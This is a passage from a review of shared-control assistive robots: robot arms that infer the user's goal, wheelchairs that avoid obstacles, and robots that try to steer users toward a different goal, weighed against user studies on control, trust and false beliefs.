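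Risk may matter too. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants rated how much in control they would feel with robots at four levels of autonomy and ranked the robots for various household tasks. They gave more weight to their own control when the stakes were high, such as when preparing a snack for a child with allergies. A robot that the user had programmed preserved the feeling of control well, even though it acted by itself. People's feeling of control therefore depends only partly on how much the robot does.

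The third study was about teaming, in which a person and a robot share a workspace but each control their own movements. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) first reported it. With 28 participants, the new scheme led to fewer collisions between person and robot than a system that first predicted a single goal, and people spent less time waiting. This supports planning for several goals at once, but it offers little evidence about the preference result, because nobody had to give up control of a machine they were steering.

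### Why users end up fighting the robot

Part of the trouble is that the robot accumulates evidence about the user's goal. In the example with the canteen and the cup, a user who has pushed left three times has to push right three times to return to even odds. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyze the algorithm as a dynamical system and find that, in general, the robot's confidence in a goal keeps growing as the user pushes toward it, and reversing it takes effort proportional to the earlier input. They suggest this as a possible reason for users' dissatisfaction.

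Assistance based on past commands is especially burdensome for a user who has just corrected a false belief. Suppose a user has pushed ten times toward the place where a mug used to be, and a bowl now stands there. When the user finally sees the mug on the other side, the robot still counts those ten pushes as evidence for the bowl. The user now gives correct commands, but the robot works against them until the new evidence outweighs the old. Someone using a sip-and-puff switch would need extra breaths to overcome this resistance.

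Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a computer search to find situations where the published implementation fails. A simulated user steered the arm toward one of two or three bottles through five intermediate points, each up to 5 cm off the straight line. The search varied the layout and the deviations to find cases where the arm took longest, up to a limit of ten seconds.

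Large deviations could make the wrong bottle more probable, but the arm could also fail when the user steered almost perfectly. If one bottle stood close behind another, the arm stopped at the front one and stayed there while the user kept steering toward the other. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The cost function drops near an object, so once the arm was next to the front bottle, the probability concentrated on it. The simulated user's commands also weakened near each intermediate point, so the pull toward the front bottle cancelled them. When the researchers removed the drop in cost, the arm reached the right bottle in both cases they examined.

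Counting only commands as evidence does not fully prevent the robot from reinforcing its own estimate. Although the robot's movement is no longer evidence, it determines the position from which the robot interprets the next command. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing as hard as possible, but would have had to "fight" the robot, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis put it. The preprint of the journal version also describes the robot pulling back toward a wrong location against the user's input.

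In the same simulations, policy blending led to the collisions Trautman had predicted, and hindsight optimization avoided them. A designer who returned to blending because users like it better would bring back this problem.

### Users who learn what the assistance does

The user model assumes that people give the same commands with assistance as without it. The participant who left one direction of movement entirely to the robot was already departing from this assumption. Aronson and Short (2024) tested it in two studies in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. They used Javdani and colleagues' method to infer the user's goal and policy blending to combine the user's commands with the robot's.

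In the first, 24 people steered a spiked ball across a screen to pop moving bubbles. They played once without assistance, once with their commands and the system's counting equally, and once with the system in full control, using their key presses only to infer which bubble to go for. People popped more bubbles the more the system did. With equal weights, ten people described steering in a general direction and leaving the fine movements to the system. With the system in full control, ten described pressing keys more or less at random, and eight gave very little input. The recorded key presses matched these descriptions.

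Random key presses are a serious problem for goal inference, which treats each one as a choice of bubble. They did no harm in the game because every bubble was worth the same, but they would do harm on a table with a mug and a bottle of cleaning fluid, where the choice of object matters.

In the second study, 30 passers-by used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups filled with candy, while the assistance pulled the arm toward points where there was no cup. In the first four trials, the user's and the system's commands had equal weight, and participants succeeded in 35 percent of attempts. Those who had succeeded at most once then got a slower arm and a weight of 0.8 for their own commands, and they succeeded in 95 percent of attempts. Everyone picked up a cup at least once, and success increased somewhat with practice. The percentages are rough because Aronson and Short did not tightly control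 the difficulty or people's earlier experience, and many participants had watched others first. But the study shows that people can learn to compensate for assistance that pulls the wrong way. A mistaken user could probably use the same skill to override correct assistance.

Some participants also began by moving the arm around to see how it responded. This is a sensible way to correct a false belief about the controls, but the user model doesn't account for it. A robot that interprets every movement as an attempt to reach something would treat a test movement as evidence that the user wanted whatever object lay in that direction.

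Javdani and his colleagues accepted this criticism early. Their 2015 paper already identifies the assumption that users don't adapt as one to remove. In *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, a 2016 workshop paper, Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa explain that their assumption that the user would stop giving commands served only to simplify the computation, and that a robot has to drop it to avoid fighting the user. They propose to start from a model of how people behave without assistance, adjust it to data recorded with assistance, and use it to predict the user's response a few steps ahead. The robot's planner would then penalize actions that users tend to resist. Since a new model changes the assistance, and the assistance changes how the user behaves, the robot would repeat the process with new data each time. The paper describes a planned experiment in a grid world but reports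 no results.

Such a model would make the robot give way where people usually resist. That suits a user who disagrees about the path, but unless the model could tell the difference, the robot would also wrongly give way to a user who resists because of a false belief.

### Only the goal is uncertain

As is usual in goal inference, the scheme uses the same state *x* for the actual situation and for the situation the user believes they are in. It also uses the same function *D* for how joystick movements move the arm without assistance and for how the user expects them to move it. The model therefore cannot represent a false belief about the scene or the controls. It also assumes that users choose the right goal, an assumption that *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* objects to.

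Assistance alone makes one of these assumptions false. The modelled user expects the arm to make the movement *D*(*u*), but it makes *a*, which includes the robot's pull. A user who behaved exactly as modelled would be wrong about the controls for as long as the robot was helping. The comments about unplanned movements fit this, as does the participant who came to like the system after learning how it behaved.

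Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* models how the operator reasons about the robot and adapts the assistance accordingly, instead of assuming that the operator ignores the robot. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed list of goals and let a language model propose new ones during the task. In a study with twelve participants, people spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with existing methods. The robot still uses the same rule to update the probabilities of the proposed goals from the user's commands.

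Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, also keep a probability for every goal, but use a neural network to turn these probabilities into a blending weight. They prove, under certain assumptions about how useful assistance is for each goal, that the best weight falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. This is compatible with the case for helping early, because their result concerns how much weight to give an expert's command, whereas hindsight optimization can change the command itself so that it serves several goals. They again model the user as noisily rational, and the robot computes the best command from the arm's actual position.

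All these methods have the same difficulty with a false belief, because Bayes' rule compares the goals only with one another. A command with a probability of 0.6 under one goal and 0.3 under another doubles the odds on the first, and so does a command with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001. The second command makes little sense under either goal, which might be a sign that the user is seeing a different situation, but the calculation discards that information.

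If a mistaken command fits another goal on the list better than the true one, the robot treats it as evidence for that goal, as with the bowl in the mug's old place. Otherwise, the robot treats it as noise. If the mug is the only object on the table, its probability stays at 1 however long the user pushes the other way, and the robot keeps pulling toward where the mug really is. Under distance-based blending, the robot would stop assisting as the hand moved away.

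The robot's persistence is useful in that case, but the user can't tell. If the robot's assistance contributes 5 cm per second and the user commands 8 cm per second in the opposite direction, the arm moves in the user's direction at 3 cm per second, and the controls just seem sluggish. The people who disliked a robot that seemed to act on its own could see all three objects and knew which one they wanted. Someone with a false belief would probably meet more resistance and have less reason to think the robot was right.

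## Wheelchairs whose drivers miss obstacles

A wheelchair driver's false belief is usually about an obstacle. They haven't seen it, or they think there is more room than there is. Hardly any driver wants to hit a wall, whatever their destination, so the chair can override a command without inferring a goal. A robot arm, by contrast, has to infer which object the user wants before it can detect a mistaken command. The chair still can't treat every approach to an obstacle as an error, because a driver who wants to eat at a table has to drive right up to it.

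Mistakes can also injure people. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 55 percent of 95 wheelchair users had had at least one accident in the previous three years. Fear of collisions keeps some people from getting a powered chair. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) reports that many care institutions ban powered wheelchairs entirely because so many residents have cognitive impairments. These residents may be able to have a powered chair only if it sometimes overrides them.

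### Stopping before a collision

The simplest design blocks commands that would steer the chair toward a nearby obstacle. How and colleagues mounted a stereo camera on a powered wheelchair and divided its view into forward-left, forward and forward-right zones. When an obstacle in one zone comes too close, the chair stops accepting commands in that direction, but the driver can still steer in the others. If the chair has stood still for about two seconds, it plays a recorded suggestion to turn toward the side with more free space, and repeats this every five seconds. The driver cannot override the block, and the recording doesn't identify the obstacle.

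Only two older adults with cognitive impairments completed the trials. The system limited their collisions and made driving feel less demanding, but they didn't finish the course any faster. An earlier chair from the same laboratory stopped when its skirt of contact sensors touched something. Of the six people with mild dementia who tried it, one became more mobile, while another disliked its slow speed and bulky appearance.

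Stopping the wheelchair protects a driver who hasn't seen an obstacle, but the driver still believes the way is clear and the chair won't go forward. Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, report that users in earlier trials found this frustrating and wanted more autonomy. The researchers compared stopping with two other kinds of assistance to find out what such users would prefer.

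Their ten participants were intended users, care-home residents aged 62 to 98 with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Five had previously failed to get permission to use a powered wheelchair. An operator with a second joystick imitated the assistance, so the researchers could compare designs without building them. They explained this before each session, but some participants still seemed to think the chair was acting by itself. Each resident did five tasks, such as entering an elevator or docking at a table, three times with each kind of assistance.

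In the stopping mode, the chair slowed within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped at 30 cm. The driver could then back away but not go forward, unless the task was to park close to something. The joystick vibrated and a voice announced "Slowing down" or "Stopping". These signals told drivers what the chair was doing but not why. One man complained that the mode kept him from hitting things but left him to find a way around them by trial and error. Three participants wanted to know more about where the obstacle was and which way to steer. One woman took the abrupt stops as a useful warning that she was doing something wrong, although she grew tired of the voice.

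### Steering around the obstacle

In the second mode, the chair turned away from any obstacle within 30 cm, usually without slowing down, and the voice announced "Turning away". In the third, the chair drove the whole route automatically, and the driver could only stop it. After each task, participants ranked the three modes. In 50 comparisons between steering correction and stopping, they preferred steering correction 28 times and stopping 9 times, with no clear preference in the rest. They preferred steering correction to automatic driving by 26 to 17. Both differences were statistically significant overall, but not within any single task, and the 50 comparisons came from only ten people.

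Participants preferred steering correction to being stopped, even though correction is arguably more intrusive because it moves the chair in a direction the driver didn't choose. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that users may be willing to give up control of direction briefly to keep control of their speed. The residents also needed more help from the researchers in the stopping mode, which may have counted against it. The assistance relied on a human operator's eyesight and judgement. Real sensors would have made more mistakes, and some participants already found the corrections jerky when they and the operator steered in different directions.

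Some residents distinguished between help with obstacles and interference with their plans. A man with impaired vision said the chair "has better depth perception than I do", but he was confused and annoyed when the voice told him to turn back, because he wanted to go another way. One woman, who said her judgement wasn't always good, wanted the chair to go where she chose "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it didn't hurt anyone.

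Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, built a chair that steers by itself, with separate methods for doorways and obstacles. For doorways, it computes its confidence that the driver is heading for each door on its map:

$$C_i = \exp(-d_i)\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,|\Delta\theta_i|\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance to the door and Δθ is the angle, in radians, between the chair's heading and the direction of the door. Below a confidence of 0.2, the chair does not help steer toward a door. If distances are in metres, a driver heading straight for a door gets help from about 1.6 m away, and one whose heading is 45 degrees off gets it from about 1.1 m. Above 0.2, the chair blends the driver's command with its own, using the confidence as the weight. It also slows down as the directions of the two commands diverge, and stops if the driver pushes the joystick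 at a right angle to the planned path.

Obstacle avoidance doesn't depend on the driver's goal. The software works out the area the chair would cover in the next tenth of a second if it followed the joystick, adds a margin that grows with speed, and checks the laser scanner's readings for obstacles in that area. If there are any, it tries directions increasingly far to either side of the command, up to 45 degrees, and takes the first safe one. The chair slows down more for larger corrections.

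The main test used 21 healthy volunteers aged 17 to 47, not wheelchair users. They drove around an office and through three doorways, the narrowest of which left only 10 cm of clearance in total, while pressing buttons in response to squares lighting up on a screen. The button task distracted them, and 76 percent had at least one collision without assistance. With assistance there was only one collision, caused by a broken wheel bearing. Assistance added an average of 3.7 seconds to the circuit, which took 32.6 seconds without it. Volunteers said they had to concentrate less with assistance, but they didn't rate the assisted chair as significantly easier to manoeuvre, more natural or more predictable.

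One experienced wheelchair user also took part, and had two minor crashes without assistance and none with it. She felt that the chair sometimes "overcompensated" when it predicted a collision, but liked being able to get close enough to a water cooler to serve herself. Drivers always controlled their speed and could back up along the planned path. Carlson and Demiris don't describe a switch for turning off obstacle avoidance or a signal explaining why the chair had turned.

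A more recent system provides a switch and some explanation. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues, 2026) adds steering to LUCI, a commercial accessory that detects obstacles and drop-offs and limits the driver's speed in each of eight zones around the chair. The steering software, called REACT, takes effect only when the safe speed in the driver's direction is very low. It then compares 21 directions within 60 degrees either side of the command, favouring those that are safe at a higher speed and close to what the driver asked for. The chair never goes faster than the driver's command.

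The balance between these two criteria determines how sharply the chair turns. REACT gives a direction that is safe at full speed 125 points more than a completely blocked one, while turning 60 degrees away from the command loses only about 52. A fully clear path 60 degrees to the side therefore scores higher than going straight ahead, unless the path ahead is safe at more than 58 percent of full speed. REACT may turn farther than Carlson and Demiris's chair, which would take the smallest turn that avoids the collision. The larger turn helps the driver keep moving but makes the correction harder to anticipate.

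Loke and colleagues tested the system with four regular users of powered wheelchairs over several sessions in a busy hospital. The driver could temporarily disable LUCI with one button and REACT with another, and a tablet showed whether REACT was on and which way it was steering. Safety incidents included collisions, dangerous drop-offs and emergency stops by the experimenters. One man, who drives with a sip-and-puff switch, had 16 incidents without assistance, 9 with LUCI and 3 with both. A skilled joystick user had 3, 3 and 2. Another joystick user, who has impaired vision, had 33, 4 and 7. The fourth participant completed only one driving session because the test chair didn't meet his seating needs.

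The three who completed the sessions rated their comfort with both kinds of assistance at 6 or 7 out of 7 by the last driving session, even though the chair often did something other than what they had commanded. Two of them said they had begun to change how they drove to make use of the assistance. These results from intended users are encouraging, but there were very few participants, and each had a different disability or way of controlling the chair.

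### Giving good drivers more control

Another design adjusts the driver's influence to how well they are driving at that moment. Robohub's *shared control for wheelchairs* describes a system by Cristina Urdiales and colleagues in which the robot's command comes from a potential field, a calculation in which the goal attracts the chair and obstacles repel it. The system adds this command to the driver's, weighting each by its local efficiency. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that efficiency combines how safe, smooth and direct the driving is. If the weights were proportional to efficiency, a driver scoring 0.3 next to a robot scoring 0.9 would have a quarter of the control.

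Unlike the confidence measures in the grasping studies, efficiency compares the command with the actual surroundings. A driver who heads for an obstacle they haven't seen scores poorly on safety and loses influence, even if their destination is clear. The chair only has to detect that the command is dangerous, not that the driver holds a false belief.

Urdiales and colleagues tested the system with 30 hospital patients who had physical disabilities and moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Patients with very different abilities drove about equally well. In a later trial, described by How and colleagues, 18 mostly older adults with disabilities drove a household course in two modes. Some couldn't finish the course when the chair only prevented collisions, but all finished when it also shared the steering. The shared mode was generally more efficient, except for users with high cognitive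 ability, who may have fought the assistance. Assistance that equalizes performance might therefore disadvantage people who need little help.

The weighting also penalizes drivers who get close to obstacles on purpose. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) used a version of it as the baseline for a different approach. In the study, 20 students were asked to steer a simulated wheelchair along a path that was drawn on the ground but unknown to the robot. When two pedestrians stood near a doorway, the path turned right just in front of it. The route was collision-free, but the baseline system rated the turn as unsafe and effectively discarded the command. Almost everyone missed the doorway at first, and drivers had to reverse 2.29 times on average.

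Jiang and colleagues' alternative is to combine the driver's and the robot's input when choosing a nearby goal, instead of averaging motor commands. The software keeps track of the direction in which the driver wants to go:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + K(u_t)\,\Delta t - \omega\,\Delta t$$

Here θ is the angle between the chair's heading and the driver's goal, *K*(*u*) is the turning rate implied by the steering command *u*, ω is the chair's actual turning rate, and Δ*t* is the time between updates. If the driver steers right at 30 degrees per second for one second and the chair hasn't turned yet, the goal is 30 degrees to the right. The angle returns to zero as the chair turns toward the goal.

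The software places the goal 2 m away at this angle. It then moves the goal to a better position nearby, away from obstacles and in the direction the goal has recently been moving. The push away from obstacles has 1.1 times the weight of the other, so that the goal ends up in front of an obstacle and not behind it. A motion planner then drives the chair toward the adjusted goal. Steering commands always affect the goal but never go directly to the motors, which avoids the problem that averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one.

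At the cluttered doorway, drivers using this system reversed only 0.12 times on average and stayed closer to the drawn path. They rated it as responsive but tended to disagree that the baseline was. The two systems performed about equally well at a doorway without pedestrians. Drivers could brake or reverse either chair but could not force it forward into an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues mention no explanation of why the chair changed course.

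As in the 2012 grasping study, the driver was right and the robot needed correcting. Tests with healthy students who could see the obstacles and had a safe path to follow can show that a system responds to good commands, but not how a driver would react if the chair avoided something they hadn't noticed. Suppose a driver steers toward a low box they can't see. Goal blending would prevent the collision by moving the goal to free floor near the box. But the driver might think the chair had drifted off course and steer back toward the box, and the software would have to move the goal again.

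### Drivers who trust the chair too much

Assistance can also make drivers pay less attention to obstacles. Using an eye tracker, Carlson and Demiris found that assistance reduced the spread of their volunteers' gaze by 16 percent horizontally and 18 percent vertically, and by more than 40 percent in both directions for the wheelchair user. Drivers spent more time looking at the screen because they no longer had to check for obstacles. This is a benefit as long as the chair detects everything, but the wheelchair user noticed that it could not detect overhanging tabletops.

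Parikh, Grassi and colleagues (2005), in *Usability Study of a Control Framework for an Intelligent Wheelchair*, tested a chair that combined a planned route, automatic obstacle avoidance and the driver's joystick commands. The chair had no sensors on its sides, and the researchers reminded participants of this before each experiment. Even so, about half of the participants hit something while sharing control with the chair, mostly because they were too confident that it would avoid obstacles. They might have seen the obstacle and still been wrong about what the chair could detect. The researchers recommend adding side sensors or having the chair keep a record of obstacles that have moved out of its laser scanner's view.

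The study recruited 50 people aged 18 to 49 and obtained complete data from 43, but doesn't report whether any of them used a wheelchair. More than 90 percent felt in control when they shared control or drove manually, with obstacle avoidance always on. Only 40 percent rated automatic driving above 5 out of 10 for control. Automatic driving was faster and took less effort, but participants found it the most frustrating mode and manual driving the least. One reason for their frustration was that they couldn't change the automatic route to pick up an object they had been asked to fetch.

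A chair's sensor-based estimate of how much room it has can also be wrong. Ezeh and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions with their probabilistic method partly to its map, whose grid cells were about as large as the gaps the virtual wheelchair had to fit through. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a corridor test in which the problem was much worse. Twenty-one healthy volunteers, nearly all new to wheelchairs, travelled about 25 m past whiteboards and inflatable figures. They drove manually, then let the chair drive, and finally shared control. In shared control, the chair blended its own route with the path implied by the joystick, giving the driver's path more weight the more often they used the joystick.

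The chair collided 158 times when it drove alone, 27 times with manual driving and 18 times with shared control. The automatic route was short but passed too close to obstacles, and drivers who could intervene corrected this. The difference between shared and manual control was not statistically significant. Because shared control always came last, practice could also explain some of its advantage. Fifteen volunteers liked shared control best, six preferred manual driving, and none preferred automatic. People who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to choose manual driving, so actual wheelchair users might like shared control less than these volunteers did.

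Several volunteers complained that the chair responded slowly. One described pushing the joystick harder because nothing seemed to happen, and others said the chair then jerked too far. The delay had given them a wrong expectation of how the controls behaved. Xu and colleagues blame the delay on the hardware, not the sharing of control, but a driver can't tell the difference and may think the chair is lagging when it is avoiding an obstacle.

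### Drivers with neglect or low vision

People with visuospatial neglect, which often follows a stroke, regularly fail to notice things on one side. In *Perceptual and locomotor factors affect obstacle avoidance in persons with visuospatial neglect*, Aravind and Lamontagne (2014) had 12 people with the condition walk through a virtual environment with moving obstacles. Eight collided with obstacles that came from the neglected side or from straight ahead. A wheelchair driver with neglect would presumably miss the same obstacles. Because these errors follow a pattern, a chair could in principle reduce the driver's control on the neglected side only.

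Trials so far have included very few drivers who miss obstacles. Leblong and colleagues tested an anti-collision module with 23 regular wheelchair users who had neurological conditions. One had neglect after a stroke and another had a restricted field of vision. For safety, they excluded people who had trouble driving, including those with paralysis on one side and the loss of half their visual field. The module stops the chair about 15 cm in front of an obstacle, or steers around it if the chair approaches at an angle. It doesn't detect holes or curb edges.

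On the hardest of three circuits, average collisions per driver fell from 2 to 0.65 with the module on, and the circuit took about five seconds longer. Five of the 23 drivers had more collisions with the module than without it. Participants didn't know when the module was on, so they got no explanation for its corrections, but they could always stop the chair by releasing the joystick. Their satisfaction was about the same with or without the module, which suggests that corrections like these needn't bother experienced drivers. The group results don't show how well the module works for someone with neglect.

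The driver in the REACT trial who had slightly more incidents with REACT than with LUCI alone was a man with low vision. He rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, but said he would do the tasks less often with it in his own surroundings. Loke and colleagues think the frequent changes of direction may have disoriented him because of his poor vision. When he tried different settings, he preferred one that turned the chair less. Slowing the chair reduces the danger without changing its direction, whereas an unexpected turn can leave a driver with poor vision unsure which way they are facing. The tablet showed the direction of each correction, but a visual display is of limited use to someone with low vision.

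Drivers can also get this information by touch. *A prototype power assist wheelchair that provides for obstacle detection and avoidance* (Simpson, LoPresti and colleagues, 2005) describes a manual wheelchair with motorized wheels, modified for people with visual impairments. The wheels become harder to turn as the chair approaches an obstacle. One blind person and four blindfolded volunteers without disabilities tested the prototype. Blindfolded volunteers know they can't see what is ahead, so they are a poor substitute for people with neglect, who may believe the way is clear and take the resistance for a fault in the chair.

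## Steering the user away from a worse choice of goal

A wheelchair can steer around a box without information about its driver's destination, but a robot arm can prevent an unstable grasp only by working toward a different goal from the one the user chose.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu, Hsu and Srinivasa built a robot that tries to lead the user to a better goal and gives up if the user insists. They object that hindsight optimization treats users as always right about their goal, although people choose bad grasps or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) argue more generally that robots increasingly have information their human partners lack, and that a robot that always follows the person makes no use of it. For example, the robot may know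 that one of two bottles is too heavy to lift.

### Estimating whether the user will follow

In this model, the robot treats the user's joystick commands only as evidence and chooses every movement of the arm itself. A robot rewarded only for reaching the best goal would ignore the user completely. An earlier version of the model, for a person and a robot carrying a table together, didn't have this problem because the table doesn't move when the two push in opposite directions. The robot has to take a stubborn partner into account to finish the task. For shared autonomy, the researchers had to add an explicit penalty for disagreement.

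The robot estimates the user's current goal and also the user's adaptability, α, which is the chance that the user will switch to the goal that the robot's motion suggests. Let *h* be the user's goal and *r* the goal the robot seems to be heading for. If the two differ, the user's next goal is

$$h' = \begin{cases} r & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ h & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

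A user with α = 0 never switches, and one with α = 1 follows immediately. The user has to work out *r* from the robot's last few movements. A step to the right clearly suggests the bottle on the right. A step straight ahead from a point midway between two bottles fits both equally well, so a user who wants the left bottle switches with probability only α/2.

The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for the other. At each step on the way, it loses 0.32 points times the probability that the user thinks it is heading for a different goal from theirs. If the user wants the left bottle, the robot loses 0.32 points for a step to the right and 0.16 for a step straight ahead. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, it loses 0.96 points over three steps of open disagreement, slightly less than the extra point it earns for the better bottle, and 1.28 over four. Disagreeing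 therefore increases its total reward only if the user is likely to give way soon.

The researchers combine all this in a POMDP with 520 states and compute the robot's policy in advance. When the robot is confident that it and the user have the same goal, it copies the user's commands.

### A stubborn user and an adaptable one

Nikolaidis and colleagues simulated two users who both initially want the left bottle, while the robot rates the right one as better. The robot initially treats five values of α, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. As they describe it, the robot first moves straight ahead, which brings the arm closer to both bottles and shows how the user reacts.

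The stubborn user (α = 0) keeps pushing left. If the joystick revealed the user's goal perfectly, one such push after a step straight ahead would lower the robot's average estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.42. A step to the right would be a stronger test, because a push to the left after it would lower the estimate to 0.25, but it would also carry twice the penalty. As the estimate falls, the expected penalty for disagreement outweighs the value of reaching the better bottle, and the robot turns left. The adaptable user (α = 0.75) changes their commands to match the robot's movement, so higher values of α become more probable and the robot goes to the right-hand bottle.

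Unlike the robot in hindsight optimization, this one sometimes moves to learn about the user. It learns whether the user will give way, but nothing about whether the user knows that the bottle is heavy.

The robot's estimate of a user's adaptability can also be wrong. The model assumes that users change their goal only because the robot leads them to, but Chen and colleagues designed their stationery experiment around the observation that people often switch goals on their own. A user who switched on their own from the left bottle to the right one would look adaptable. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the summary paper, describes a pilot of the table-carrying task that used a model in which people remember only the robot's last action. In 23 percent of cases, the person and the robot kept switching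 at the same moment, and when people went back to their original choice, the robot wrongly treated this as adaptation. A memory of three steps fixed the problem for the table, but the bottle experiment went back to one step because most participants who switched were reacting to the robot's previous movement.

In 1,000 simulated runs, stubborn users (α = 0) sometimes ended up with the robot's preferred bottle instead of their own. They had happened to push forward at the start, and by the time the robot identified them as stubborn, the arm was so close to the better bottle that it kept going there.

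### Fifty-one people and two bottles

To test the model, the researchers recruited 51 people from the local community and had them clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Participants used a joystick to command the arm to move left, right or forward. After two practice runs, each participant chose which bottle to pick up first, and the experimenters then made the other bottle the better goal. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots. One always went to the better bottle, one used mutual adaptation, and one always helped with the user's own goal, as in hindsight optimization.

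With mutual adaptation, 9 of 16 participants guided the arm to the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once, so three followed the robot and later went back to another choice. With the compliant robot, 15 of 17 kept to their own bottle in every trial. In interviews, only one person who had switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behavior. The robot's movements caused most of the switching.

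Mutual adaptation also scored significantly higher than compliance and significantly lower than the robot that never gave way. These differences mean little by themselves, because the score depended only on which bottle the arm reached, and the robot that never gave way got the maximum by design.

On average, participants rated their trust in the mutually adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 and their collaboration with it at 3.91. Both ratings were significantly higher than those for the robot that always went to the better bottle (*p* = 0.010 for trust and 0.017 for collaboration). Neither differed significantly from the ratings for the compliant robot, which had the highest trust ratings of the three.

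The researchers conclude that their robot improves performance while keeping a high level of trust. The comparison with the compliant robot is only weak evidence that trust stayed high. The average trust rating for mutual adaptation had a standard error of 0.18, and the groups were small, so a real loss of a third of a point could easily have gone undetected. In their earlier table-carrying experiment, the researchers tested whether ratings were worse by more than a set margin. That is the right test for this kind of claim, but they report no such test for the bottle experiment.

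The comparison with the robot that never gave way has another weakness. The experimenters told participants in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They report no such warning for the group whose robot never gave way, although that robot ignored its users most, so some of the group's distrust may have been surprise.

People may still dislike a robot that never gives way. In Fu and colleagues' recent study, 8 of 12 participants ranked the same comparison system last, and participants complained that it "often resisted their inputs".

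### Correction or deference

Neither bottle in the experiment was better than the other, though the paper presents the experiment as a case of users learning a better strategy that they may not have known about. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the "better" one was whichever the participant had not chosen. The experimenters gave participants no reason to prefer it and did not ask what they believed about the bottles before or after. So the experiment did not create a false belief or measure whether one was removed.

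The choice was also easy to give up, because participants had to take both bottles and were only deciding which to take first. Someone who finds the arm keeps drifting right may go along with it to get the job done, without concluding that the right-hand bottle is better. The 9 of 16 who switched show how many people will follow a robot that pulls the other way. Participants had no way to tell which choice was worse, so there is no reason to expect a different number if the robot had pulled toward the worse one. A robot with an outdated record of the room could lead people away from a correct choice by the same method.

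A better test would give participants a real misconception, for instance about which bottle is full, and ask them about it again afterwards. The robot would also sometimes be wrong. If participants followed it as often when it was wrong as when it was right, they would be deferring to it.

In the table-carrying experiments, the user's preference is closer to a real mistake. Participants worked online, clicking buttons and watching videos of a robot helping to carry a table out of a room. The robot could face the door or face away from it. Facing the door was better because the robot's sensors could then see the exit, but the experimenters encouraged people to prefer the other orientation by pointing out that the table was already turned slightly that way. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports that mutual adaptation made teams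 more effective than a robot that only adapted to the person, while maintaining trust.

According to Nikolaidis, 57 percent of participants switched to the better way with mutual adaptation, compared with 26 percent after cross-training, in which person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. Some participants worked out that the robot's goal was to face the door. Several of those who switched were instead working around what they saw as a limitation of the robot, explaining that someone had programmed it to move this way or that it probably couldn't move backwards.

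A study of robot speech provides stronger evidence that people defer to robots. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) reports a study with 151 online participants in which the robot said "Let's rotate the table clockwise" when a person kept disagreeing. Everyone in that group switched, compared with 60 percent of those whose robot never spoke. The command contained no information about doors or sensors. When the robot instead claimed to know the best way, 79 percent switched, and many participants didn't believe the claim. The greater effect of the plain command suggests that many participants were willing to do as they were told.

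Nikolaidis and co-authors ran all these experiments, and they ran the table studies online. An independent replication with a real arm and users with disabilities would be valuable, because the effort needed to insist on a goal depends on the interface. Pushing a joystick left a few more times is easy, but someone using a sip-and-puff switch might give up from fatigue, and the robot would then infer that they are adaptable. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) describes an attempt to bring the model to a web interface, but the model was unfinished and the user studies had not yet been done.

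### Letting the user see the robot fail

The same group has also modelled a false belief directly. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), a person and a robot repeatedly clear a table, and the person doesn't know what the robot can do. The robot doesn't know where a green bin is, so if it reaches for the nearer bottle, it may push the green bin into a blue bin and knock the blue bin off the table. It also can't lift the farther bottle, which is full of water.

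The model has two tables of rewards, one with the true reward for each pair of actions and one with the rewards the person expects. The person responds to each robot action with the action that has the highest reward in their own table. After seeing what an action leads to, they learn its true rewards with probability α. In the bottle experiment, α was instead the probability that the person followed the robot.

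The robot can therefore teach the person something by failing on purpose. If it knocks the blue bin down in the first round, the person will probably move one of the bins out of the way in the next. They still won't know that they should empty the farther bottle, because they haven't seen the robot fail to lift it. A person who had adopted the robot's plan, as the mutual adaptation model assumes, would know what to do about both the bins and the bottle. In an experiment, teams did significantly better when the robot assumed partial learning than when it assumed complete adaptation.

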